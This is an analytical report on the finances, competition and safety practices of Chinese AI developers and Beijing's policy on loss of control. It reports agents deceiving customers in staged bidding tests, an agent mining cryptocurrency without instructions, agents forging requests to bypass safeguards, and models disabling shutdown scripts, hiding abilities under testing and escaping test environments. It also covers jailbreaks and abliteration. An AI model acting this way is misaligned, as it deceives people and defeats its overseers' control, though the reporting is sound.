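Zhipu and MiniMax raised $560 million and $620 million in their Hong Kong listings in January, according to Egypt Independent. Listed companies must publish accounts, so outsiders can see what the race costs. The table compares their results for the first half of 2026, from Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) and MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Zhipu's amounts are in dollars at the company's own exchange rate.

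| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Revenue growth on a year earlier | 400% | 283% |
| Gross margin | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Research as a multiple of revenue | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Loss for the period | $308 million | $358 million |

Research accounts for most of these losses. Zhipu's operating loss of 2.15 billion yuan was almost equal to its research budget of 2.13 billion. MiniMax's gross profit and other income fell about $28 million short of its selling and administrative costs, and it spent ten times that amount on research. On these figures, either company would come close to breaking even if it stopped developing new models and kept its customers.

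A company that stopped alone would soon lose those customers, but under a common halt the weaker firms would keep them and avoid their current losses. The accounts support the pessimist's second premise for a company acting alone, but much less clearly for a common limit. Shareholders would probably still object to a common limit because they have paid for growth. At the end of August, Zhipu's market value was several hundred times its half-year revenue.

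Neither company can expect to cover its costs soon. MiniMax held $1.3 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June, enough for a little over two years at its current adjusted loss. J.P. Morgan analysts expected Zhipu to reach an adjusted profit by 2028, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). Zhipu's half-year revenue was about 30% below the average forecast. Both companies may need to raise money again before they can cover their costs, and a better model is the most persuasive thing they can offer investors. Zhipu told shareholders that every sharp rise in its revenue had followed an improvement in its models, and that it had not paused development when the industry cooled.

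### Price wars and richer rivals

China's AI price war hurts companies that are slow to improve their models or cut prices. Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long, for access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. DeepSeek has pushed these prices so low that analysts speak of a "DeepSeek death zone", where a rival charges more for the same ability or offers less for the same price. A complex test task cost $0.03 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $3.15 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* (2026).

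A company can leave the death zone by offering lower prices or better performance, and either usually requires a new model. Shares in MiniMax and Zhipu fell when DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. During off-peak hours, DeepSeek charged 0.02 yuan, or about a third of a US cent, per million tokens of input already stored on its servers. Alibaba cut the price of its Qwen3.8-Flash to 1 yuan per million input tokens, according to Soha's *AI Trung Quốc rơi vào “Khủng hoảng thừa”*. Zhipu had released GLM-5.3-Flash in August at a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2.

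Zhipu's gross margin fell from 50% to 26.4% in a year, mainly because of a change in what it sells rather than price cuts. It moved from installing models on customers' own machines to selling API access, which has a lower margin. The margin on API access rose from slightly below zero to 24.6%, and Zhipu said its cost per token had fallen by 80% since the start of the year. Developers can survive low prices if their costs fall faster than prices, but this again depends on new models and better engineering.

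Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can tolerate losses on models for longer because they earn money elsewhere. Before the lunar new year holiday, Alibaba promised users 3 billion yuan in subsidies, according to *China's AI labs unleash new models and bubble tea* (2026), apparently a news report reposted on the blog techonhuman. That sum is more than Zhipu spent on research in the following half-year. Alibaba can also recover some of the cost by renting servers to companies that use its models. Its cloud and AI business grew by 45% in the year to the June quarter.

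The big companies also own stakes in their smaller rivals, so they stand to gain even if a younger company builds the best model. Alibaba and Tencent have invested in Moonshot, and Tencent was among the largest investors in DeepSeek's second round. The big companies could withstand a pause, but they have little reason to volunteer for one while the price war is weakening their competitors.

### Sixteen models in one month

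Chinese developers released 16 new models in September 2026, as Dario Amodei and Sam Altman called for a slower pace, according to a Nikkei Asia count cited by NDTV Profit. *不聽美企喊放慢？日媒：大陸AI開發仍在加速*, in the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News, reports that the count covered ten leading companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. Nikkei counted only newly developed models, including those for images and speech, and left out products that improve on another company's model.

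The count does not show that Chinese companies sped up in response to the call to slow down. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and developers had probably trained most of the September models before then. Several of those models were small, cheap versions that did not advance the frontier. American companies kept releasing models too. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

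According to BenchLM, a website that tracks AI benchmarks, eight leading Chinese companies released 2 large language models in the first quarter of 2026, 17 in the second and 20 in the third. American companies released 59 over the same nine months, about 50% more. These totals count a small upgrade the same as a new flagship, so they are a poor guide to capability, but they do show that Chinese releases became more frequent.

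Some people in the Chinese industry have rejected the slowdown. A DeepSeek engineer who worked on V4.1 said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, according to NDTV Profit. On the day of the American launches, Alibaba announced plans for a Qwen model with 5 to 10 trillion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), up from about 2.4 trillion in its August flagship.

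However, the commercial return on frequent releases may be shrinking. Analysts quoted by Soha see "model fatigue" among Chinese users, who increasingly respond only to large improvements or large price cuts. Business customers care more about reliability, data security and switching costs. If this continues, companies could release fewer minor versions without losing much, but they would still have a strong incentive to rush the major ones, which matter most for safety.

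### Why companies give models away

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model without paying, but the company gains users it could not otherwise reach. Foreign businesses can try the model on their own servers without sending data to China, programmers build tools around it, and some of these users later pay the company for hosting or support. MiniMax, which releases some of its models openly, earned 60.8% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026.

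Chinese AI models have spread rapidly, including in the United States. Airbnb has used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending by steering staff towards cheaper models such as Kimi and GLM. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese models accounted for nearly 60% of US companies' use in July, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). This figure may overstate the Chinese share of the wider American market, because developers there can switch models easily and probably care more about price than most companies do.

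Much of this popularity does not turn into revenue. In August, eight of the ten models that had processed the most tokens on OpenRouter over the past month were Chinese, yet customers spent more on American models. The Business Times' *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* reported that Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories. Low prices explain part of the gap. Open weights also limit revenue because other companies can host the same model and keep the fee, which prevents the developer from charging much more than the cost of running it.

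Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) profiles four Chinese open-model families and describes several ways of turning adoption into business, but calls the long-term viability of these strategies uncertain. Zhipu is considering agreements under which foreign cloud companies would host its open models and share the revenue, according to Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı*. For now, investors cover the shortfall. *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that Moonshot was seeking two rounds of funding while open-weight AI lost money.

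These losses give companies a motive to close their best models, but in the most prominent case of 2026, Moonshot published the weights of its flagship, Kimi K3, ten days after launch. During those ten days it could sell access without competition from other hosts. The model's size gave it some protection afterwards, since few customers own enough hardware to run 2.8 trillion parameters. Alibaba and DeepSeek may not do the same with their next flagships. The government may also decide for them, as Reuters has reported that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to advanced Chinese models.

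In a safety agreement, limits on open weights would be commercially harder for Chinese AI companies to accept than a three-month release delay, because they win foreign customers by publishing their weights. A ban on publishing the weights of the most dangerous models would therefore hurt Moonshot more than OpenAI, which already keeps its best models closed.

### Scarce chips and distillation

American export controls have made compute expensive and hard to find in China, so companies there work hard to get better results from less of it. Kimi K3 has a mixture-of-experts design, in which only 16 of the network's 896 specialised parts are active at a time. This greatly reduces the computation for each answer. Zhipu built GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 on long tasks for one more month, without making the model larger. Zhipu says this raised the completion rate on its own coding test by more than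 50%, though no outsider has confirmed the figure.

Companies are also moving work to Chinese chips. Zhipu reports running its models on a cluster of more than 100,000 of them, but acknowledged that shortages at busy times had affected the quality of its service. DeepSeek still depends on Nvidia for its most complex training but is working with Huawei to shift more of it. Scarcity slows companies, but it also gives an advantage to those that find shortcuts.

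Distillation is the most disputed shortcut. A developer normally needs a great deal of compute and skilled labour to find out which answers and methods work, and distillation lets it skip some of that search. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspected exchanges, involving a partly different set of companies.

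Moonshot's denial that K3 owed its performance to distillation remains the clearest public reply from a company. Moonshot did not respond to The Straits Times about a separate White House accusation that it had trained the model on restricted Nvidia chips. China's commerce ministry defended the industry as a whole in September, saying that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use and that US security agencies were treating individual firms' interests as matters of national security, according to the South Korean outlet OhmyNews (*'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가*).

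The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much of the Chinese models' ability came from Claude. A few thousand well-chosen answers could help more than millions of routine ones, and a company might collect answers only to compare Claude with its own model. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in making the accusation. But fake accounts on this scale would be hard to explain as ordinary curiosity, and a company with skilled engineers but too few chips has an incentive to use distillation.

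Distillation also makes a company dependent on the competitor it copies. Its engineers can learn from Claude's answers only while Claude is better than their own model. A pause by American developers would therefore slow progress through distillation as well, though Chinese companies could still improve their models through their own research.

### Whether followers set the pace

If Chinese companies mostly follow American ones, their haste may matter less than pessimists assume. Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index in July but had dropped to ninth by mid-September, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The index still showed a wide gap in late November, and estimates of the lag ranged from three to nine months. By this measure, Chinese companies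 that move faster release cheap versions of American advances sooner but don't push the frontier forward themselves.

Such estimates can overstate or understate the lag. They compare public models, so they miss any stronger systems that American laboratories are testing internally. Companies can also tune models to do well on benchmarks. Forecasts of the lag have been poor as well. K3 appeared at least six months before Amodei and many others had expected a Chinese model to come so close to the best American ones, according to Fortune (2026).

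A general index is also an unreliable measure of particular dangers. Zhipu claims that its models beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. It also says that GLM-5.3 matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on some tests of finding software flaws but did worse on the harder task of exploiting them. If these claims are even roughly right, a company can be months behind overall but close to the frontier in a skill that matters for catastrophic risk.

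Followers can also change what the leader does. K3's release cut Nvidia's value by almost $600 billion. As Chinese models caught up, OpenAI lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, and Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5. When Trump spoke about safety controls on American models, he said he did not want restrictions that meant "we come in second to China". Amodei's own proposal has the same limit, because he argued that the United States can slow down only by as much as its lead. On that reasoning, each month that Chinese companies gain leaves American companies one month less for caution, even if no Chinese model ever takes the lead.

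### What is specific to China

American developers have the same incentives on a much larger scale. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion, and in the autumn OpenAI was worth about $954 billion and Anthropic about $1.3 trillion at private-market prices. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July. The combined annualised revenue of Zhipu, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax is about $4.4 billion, although the companies gave their figures at different times and may have calculated them differently. The profit motive does not make Chinese companies any less able to accept limits than American ones, which have far more money at stake.

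Chinese AI companies have less room to slow down alone than American ones. Zhipu keeps about a quarter of its revenue after the direct costs of serving customers, and MiniMax keeps about a fifth. Each spends more than twice its revenue on research. They face dozens of domestic competitors, several of which can give models away. A voluntary pledge among three or four leading American laboratories could cover most frontier AI development in the United States. A similar pledge in China would have to include many more companies, and those outside it would gain immediately.

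State money is another difference. China Mobile and the Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund, both state-backed, have invested in Moonshot, according to The Business Times' *China’s Moonshot AI in talks on pre-IPO funds at US$50 billion value* (2026). State investors provided more than a fifth of DeepSeek's second round. This money can protect a company from market pressure for a while, but it also gives public bodies a financial stake in a high valuation. In DeepSeek's first round, the national AI investment fund was the only outside investor to receive voting rights. The state therefore has a say in the company's plans, while Tencent, which has far more to spend on its own models, does not.

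## How Chinese companies treat catastrophic risk

In August 2026 Zhipu announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was good at finding software flaws and might help attackers. Zhipu was apparently the first Chinese developer to stage a release explicitly for safety reasons, according to Inferential Gap's *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (2026). Chinese companies have more often made general promises about severe risks and published little that would let outsiders check them.

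### What the companies have promised

Zhipu is the only Chinese company that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories agreed to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. On paper, Zhipu imposed the fourth and fifth levels of restraint on itself. By the February 2025 deadline, an independent tracker had found no evidence that Zhipu had acted on any of the commitments' five key areas. Zhipu still advertised its signature to investors in the prospectus for its January 2026 listing.

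More Chinese companies have signed a domestic pledge, the AI Security and Safety Commitments, which China's AI Industry Alliance launched in December 2024. It had more than 20 signatories by May 2026. They promise, among other things, to "vigorously advance frontier safety and security research". This promise is hard to break, since almost any research would count, and Inferential Gap found that the signatories had not publicly explained how they were carrying it out.

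No Chinese company seems to have published a framework that names a capability at which it would stop training or withhold a model. The nearest Chinese equivalent is a voluntary scheme from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. The lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) applies the scheme, which sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Under the scheme, a model in the red zone should not be developed or deployed further until the danger is under control.

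The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, has marked Chinese companies down for these gaps. In December 2025 its *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave the three it assessed a D or D-minus, against C-plus or C for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its reviewers credited the Chinese companies with practices that domestic rules require, such as incident reporting and content labels. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rated Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers.

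### Zhipu's letter and its two-week delay

On 11 July 2026, Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie told staff in an internal letter that the company planned to spend on the order of ten billion, presumably yuan, on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behavior from its internal computations. "The more powerful the capabilities, the more robust the safety constraints must be," Tang wrote. Ten billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) would be nearly five times what Zhipu spent on all its research in the first half of the year.

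The letter also had a commercial purpose. Zhipu was selling about $4 billion of new shares at the time, and Tang had to explain to staff and investors why fundamental research should come before quick revenue. Julia Chen, who writes Inferential Gap, has spent most of her career in China's AI sector, according to Roots of Progress' *Julia Chen*. She takes the plan seriously but suggests that an early test is whether Zhipu starts hiring in large numbers for interpretability jobs.

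The GLM-5.3 release offers firmer evidence, because Zhipu changed what it did. Subscribers to its coding services got the model at once. Zhipu planned to have selected security partners test it next, then open API access, and release the weights last. It ran a classifier and a monitor of the model's reasoning on its own servers to catch harmful cyber activity. Neither safeguard covers downloaded copies, so for the open version Zhipu relied on training the model to refuse harmful requests. It conceded that "no developer can guarantee control" once weights are public.

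That training may not hold for long. Researchers have shown that a cheap technique called abliteration, which suppresses the internal signals associated with refusal, can disable much of a model's caution without retraining. Zhipu did not say whether its partners would test GLM-5.3 after such tampering. Chen also objects to the fixed release date, because a safety test does little good if a bad result does not delay the release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic chose a more lasting restriction, requiring organisations to register to use their models most capable of exploiting flaws.

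The delay probably cost Zhipu very little, because paying customers could already use the model and for two weeks no other host could sell it more cheaply. Moonshot had held back the weights of Kimi K3 for almost as long, and Chen thinks it did so for technical reasons. The episode therefore shows that a Chinese company will adjust the order of a release when a model becomes dangerous enough, but it is almost no evidence of whether the company would give up revenue.

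### Counting 857 releases

In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published the broadest survey so far of what Chinese developers disclose. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the survey examined 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun.

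| Safety disclosure | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A published result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| A published result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The nine models in the second row are among the 31 in the first. The other 13 models are not in the table, and presumably came with a safety statement that did not meet the standard.

According to the Arabic news site Arab48, SemiAnalysis searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for safety results, meaning a number or a substantive conclusion about a named model. The results could concern harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. SemiAnalysis did not count general claims that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe, and it did not apply a flagship model's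 results to its smaller versions.

Because of these rules, the headline figure may understate how often companies publish safety results for their most powerful models. The total includes 116 research models and goes back to 2021, before developers anywhere routinely published such results. The rules also affect comparisons between companies, and SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank them on safety. Alibaba publishes Qwen models in many sizes, so testing one flagship barely changes its share, while a start-up with few releases could reach a respectable share by testing one model. Start-ups can therefore appear more open than large groups even if they test no more. They may also have more reason to disclose results, because they have to persuade foreign customers who do not know them, but the count cannot separate this effect from that of having fewer models.

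In another way, the count is too generous, because a score for toxic language is enough to qualify. Even the nine models with results at launch may not have been tested for any catastrophic risk. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together. This finding matters more than the 3.6% because it concerns the models that a safety agreement would cover. In May, Inferential Gap had similarly found that none of eight leading developers reported a safety evaluation in their latest launch documents.

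American companies disclose more, but SemiAnalysis gave no figure for them, so the size of the difference is unknown. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or model cards for some of their major launches. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute complained that these documents neglected some risks and relied on external reviewers who were not truly independent.

### What outside tests have found

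The safeguards of Chinese models vary so much that an average would be misleading. In November 2025, Holistic AI, which sells AI testing and governance services, measured how often models gave safe answers and how often they resisted jailbreaks. The table shows some of the results, as reported in TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*.

| Model | Safe answers | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | over 99% | 100% |
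| MiniMax M2 | over 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | over 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | 94% | 87% |
| Kimi K2 | 81% | 42% |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B | 87% | 32% |

In one vendor's test of older models, MiniMax's model did as well as Anthropic's, even though MiniMax is one of the smaller companies and loses money. Alibaba, which has far greater resources, had the weakest result on jailbreaks. One such test is weak evidence, but it suggests that how well a company protects its models depends on more than money.

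Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, runs a broader monitoring platform that tests models from 15 developers around the world for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. On the honesty benchmark in its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, only four models scored above 80 out of 100 and 30% scored below 50, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. Dishonesty is an early warning sign for loss of control, since a dishonest model may misstate what it can do. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* found in its report for the first quarter of 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

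In Concordia's data on 47 models, American developers do better on average mostly because of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the other American developers look much like the Chinese ones, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. If so, competitive pressure in China cannot fully explain weak safeguards, because those other American companies have similar ones.

Western government institutes have published less that helps with this comparison. CAISI reported shortcomings and risks in DeepSeek's models in September 2025, but Chinese readers may discount a verdict from a US agency. Britain's AI Security Institute found that testers needed up to seven hours to break the safeguards of some models, which it did not name. Researchers at the China Media Project got instructions for explosives and poisons out of DeepSeek-R1 in about five minutes, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China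 Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*. The testers and tasks differed, so the two times are only a rough guide. But DeepSeek's own technical papers also suggest that its models are easier to break, reporting a jailbreak rate up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI.

Most evidence on loss of control comes from staged experiments. The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* reported that Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits. In one study, researchers from Beihang University and other institutions told agents what their product could do and what a customer wanted, then had them bid for the contract. Agents made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview, 84% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp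 and 88% with Kimi-K2. When the agents could learn from earlier rounds, deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. American models behaved similarly.

Two cases happened outside such experiments. Developers of ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, said the agent had opened a connection to an outside computer without instructions and diverted computing resources to mine cryptocurrency. Security systems stopped it. In September 2026 DeepSeek disclosed that agents in its production training system had tried to forge user requests and bypass safeguards, after which it tightened access controls. Reuters found no evidence that any Chinese agent had independently escaped to the wider internet. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, cautioned that companies may not report such incidents publicly.

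A Chinese-speaking hacker has already used AI agents, including some based on DeepSeek and Kimi models and an older version of Claude, to attack as many as 100 organisations, according to a Forbes report cited by NDTV Profit. Shanghai AI Laboratory's first round of tests in 2025 was more reassuring about the most extreme dangers. It covered seven areas, including biological and chemical risks and self-replication, and placed every recent frontier model, Chinese or foreign, in the green or yellow zone, though those models are now more than a year old.

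### What government-linked tests measure

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank, runs the most regular Chinese programme of safety tests with the AI Industry Alliance. The tests mainly cover content and ordinary software security. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so one programme can test for anything from insulting answers to insecure code.

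CAICT's first benchmark, in April 2024, touched on loss of control, with categories for "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". Responses in these categories can show what a model writes about power, but an agent with tools might behave differently. Later rounds tested resistance to attacks such as prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take over a model, and the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucinations, according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, first concluded that the programme had shrunk. He later corrected this in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* because he had missed a detailed set of tests on coding models.

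In those tests, published in July 2025, CAICT examined 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. In separate work with the payments company Ant Group, it found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes involved sensitive categories and called this a "new type of content security risk". CAICT anonymises most of its results, so a weak score does little damage to a company's reputation.

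The 2026 programme comes closer to addressing the dangers that worry frontier researchers. It includes automated tests of agents and a measure of how independently AI can write code, which could be relevant to recursive self-improvement. But companies register voluntarily, and CAICT's five categories follow the parts of an AI product, from infrastructure to applications, rather than the ways a model could cause mass harm. An American negotiator would learn little from a CAICT certificate about whether a model can help build a weapon.

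Two other Chinese safety benchmarks had lapsed by mid-2025. SuperCLUE-Safety had not been updated since January 2024, and Flames, which Shanghai AI Laboratory developed with Fudan University, had not been updated since December 2023.

### Why the companies disclose so little

One explanation is that people in these companies do not believe in catastrophic risk. Many of the researchers Julia Chen has spoken to find the scenarios far-fetched, or expect the government to step in before things get that bad. Lab staff often told her that whoever deploys an open model is responsible for its misuse. She says her sample is small, and she suspects the answers are instinctive because these people work exhausting hours and have little time to consider the question. Disbelief is not universal. Tang and Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, have each signed a statement of the International Dialogues on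 AI Safety. A research team at ByteDance interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known American to warn that AI could wipe out humanity.

Another possibility is that companies believe in the danger but would fall behind if they acted alone. Serious testing and monitoring use chips that could otherwise go toward building a better model. OpenAI's system for applying its safety rules during deployment has taken up to 16% of the computing power associated with some launches, which would be a heavy burden for a company already turning customers away. Ivan Su of the financial-services firm Morningstar said that for smaller Chinese developers, which have no other business to fall back on, "stalling out is an existential risk", according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

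Cost is a better explanation for why companies don't run tests than for why they don't publish results. Publishing results from a completed test costs almost nothing, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance also rarely publish results, even though they could afford testing. Chen also points to a lack of outside pressure. No Chinese rule requires companies to publish dangerous-capability tests, and Chinese companies do not face the campaign groups and worried employees who press American laboratories.

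Companies may also be testing in private. DeepSeek says it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks, and Alibaba and Moonshot say they test regularly. This is plausible, and SemiAnalysis did not assume that missing results meant missing tests. But Alibaba, Zhipu and Xiaomi have only begun to set up specialised internal teams for safety evaluation, according to El Balad, an Egyptian outlet that summarised the Reuters review. Mature private testing programmes are therefore unlikely to account for all 813 releases without published results. Private tests would also not help much with shared standards, since the other government needs results it can read.

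The last explanation is that Chinese companies are far enough behind American ones to wait. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, said in September that Chinese developers might not see incidents like those in America until they had advanced further, and called for "a balance between driving AI development and managing AI risk". ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the lag at six to seven months, which gives Chinese companies time to watch American accidents and copy the fixes.

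This explanation fits Zhipu's conduct best. The company ignored its Seoul deadline when its models were weaker, but released a model in stages once it had one that could find thousands of real software flaws. If waiting is the main reason, other Chinese developers should do the same as their models reach that level. But they would have little time to prepare. In June Tang told Elon Musk that China would have a model on a par with Anthropic's Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Companies that start building evaluation teams only when such a model is ready would be learning to test on their most dangerous system yet.

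None of these explanations rules out a shared limit. The DeepSeek engineer who distrusts Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, might object less to a rule that also bound those two companies and left open models available. Tang has gone somewhat further and written that "we must also start thinking seriously about how to regulate it". He did not say what the rule should be, or whether he would accept one that delayed Zhipu's next model.

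## What Beijing says about catastrophic risk and what it rewards

Chinese officials have warned in writing since September 2024 that AI could escape human control, and their warnings have become more specific each year. Over the same period the state has set targets for spreading AI through the economy, bought stakes in developers and steered them towards Chinese chips. The pessimist's third premise is that Beijing shares its companies' interest in speed or will not override it. Whether that is true depends on whether Beijing gives priority to keeping AI under control or to promoting it when the two conflict.

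### The warnings and their authors

The main official text is the AI Safety Governance Framework, now in its third version. National Technical Committee 260, which sets cybersecurity standards, wrote all three versions under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The table shows what each version added on loss of control. It draws on The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* for the first two and on the committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) for the third.

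| Version | What it added on loss of control |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control |
| September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; a new principle of "preventing loss of control" |
| September 2026 | AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement; a call to study common rules for catastrophic risk |

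The third version treats some of the danger as already present. The committee cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to raise their scores. The last example closely resembles the Hugging Face attack, although the committee names no company.

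None of the three versions is law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told the television programme News 1+1 that the new framework is not mandatory but gives regulators a yardstick for measuring companies. That gives it some indirect force, since officials can cite it when they want to discipline a developer. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists companies among the framework's drafters, alongside research institutes and the regulator's technical centre.

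The committee's priorities are less clear. It calls innovation the "first priority" and, in the same sentence, makes preventing risk both the starting point and the goal. On catastrophic risk, it asks only for research into rules that everyone could accept, and it names no capability that should stop a release. Its list of security risks includes models that deceive their testers as well as export controls by "individual countries", which covers American chip policy. But the committee is frank that the fragile safeguards of open models are a weakness in China's own approach.

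China's leaders have made the same point about control in general terms. Premier Li Qiang warned in June 2026 that the world risked "losing control" of technology if governments regulated too slowly, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid losing control*. In July, Xi called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). Xi's speeches don't legally bind companies, but officials take their direction from them. The drafters of the September framework repeated his phrase and presented their work as an answer to his four questions about AI.

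Xi also used the speech to encourage open-source AI and to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar Chinese complaint about American technology controls. He wanted the "fine steed of AI" to gallop "with both speed and stability". Officials looking to the speech for guidance will find support for both speed and caution.

### An institute without a testing role

CnAISDA, the network of institutes that China presents as its AI safety institute, began outside the government ministries. The people behind it included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computing; and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University scholar who advises the State Council. They launched it in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025),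 which drew on dozens of interviews, concluded that the network's leaders have a credible claim to government support. It could not establish their exact relationship with the government. The network's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

The body known in English as the China AI Safety and Development Association has a Chinese name that puts development before safety and calls it a research network. One member, a research centre under the industry ministry, has little background in AI, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent the interests of industrial development.

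They think Beijing backs the network mainly because it wants a place in international discussions, and they found no sign that it would impose binding requirements on developers. That judgement dates from June 2025, before the incidents of 2026 gave officials more reason to worry. Still, the founders include people who had warned about catastrophic risk for years, and they may be able to use the network to raise their concerns with the leadership.

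### What the state promotes

The government's main AI programme, AI Plus, aims to put AI to use in factories, hospitals, schools and public services. At Davos in January, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said the targets were 70% penetration of AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, according to Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026). Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026) reports that AI adoption in major Chinese industries had already passed 80% by July, though that figure may count any use of AI, not only agents. It also values China's AI industries at more than 1 trillion yuan in 2025 and forecasts growth of over 30% in 2026.

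AI Plus rewards adoption more than frontier research. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* reports that the panellists broadly agreed that China treats AI as a way to raise productivity across the whole economy and plays down the race for ever-larger models. A hospital or a machine-tool factory can meet its target with a year-old model. A cap on the largest training runs would therefore interfere much less with AI Plus than with Moonshot's or Alibaba's plans.

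Beijing may be willing to slow its own AI developers to gain independence from American suppliers. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which began in 2026, gives high priority to breakthroughs in semiconductors and other core technologies. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China at the end of 2025, but Beijing was prepared to hold back orders so that companies would switch to Chinese chips, according to the Russian business site Inc. Russia. If the report is right, Beijing will put some goals ahead of its companies' speed, at least for a while, but this doesn't show whether it would do the same for safety.

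Public money, including the state's stakes in DeepSeek and Moonshot, encourages developers to move quickly. Several Chinese cities also offer compute vouchers, which cover part of the cost of renting processing capacity. City governments that subsidise a developer want a successful product, jobs and perhaps a stock-market listing in return, and a long safety delay would postpone all three.

### How Beijing judges officials and companies

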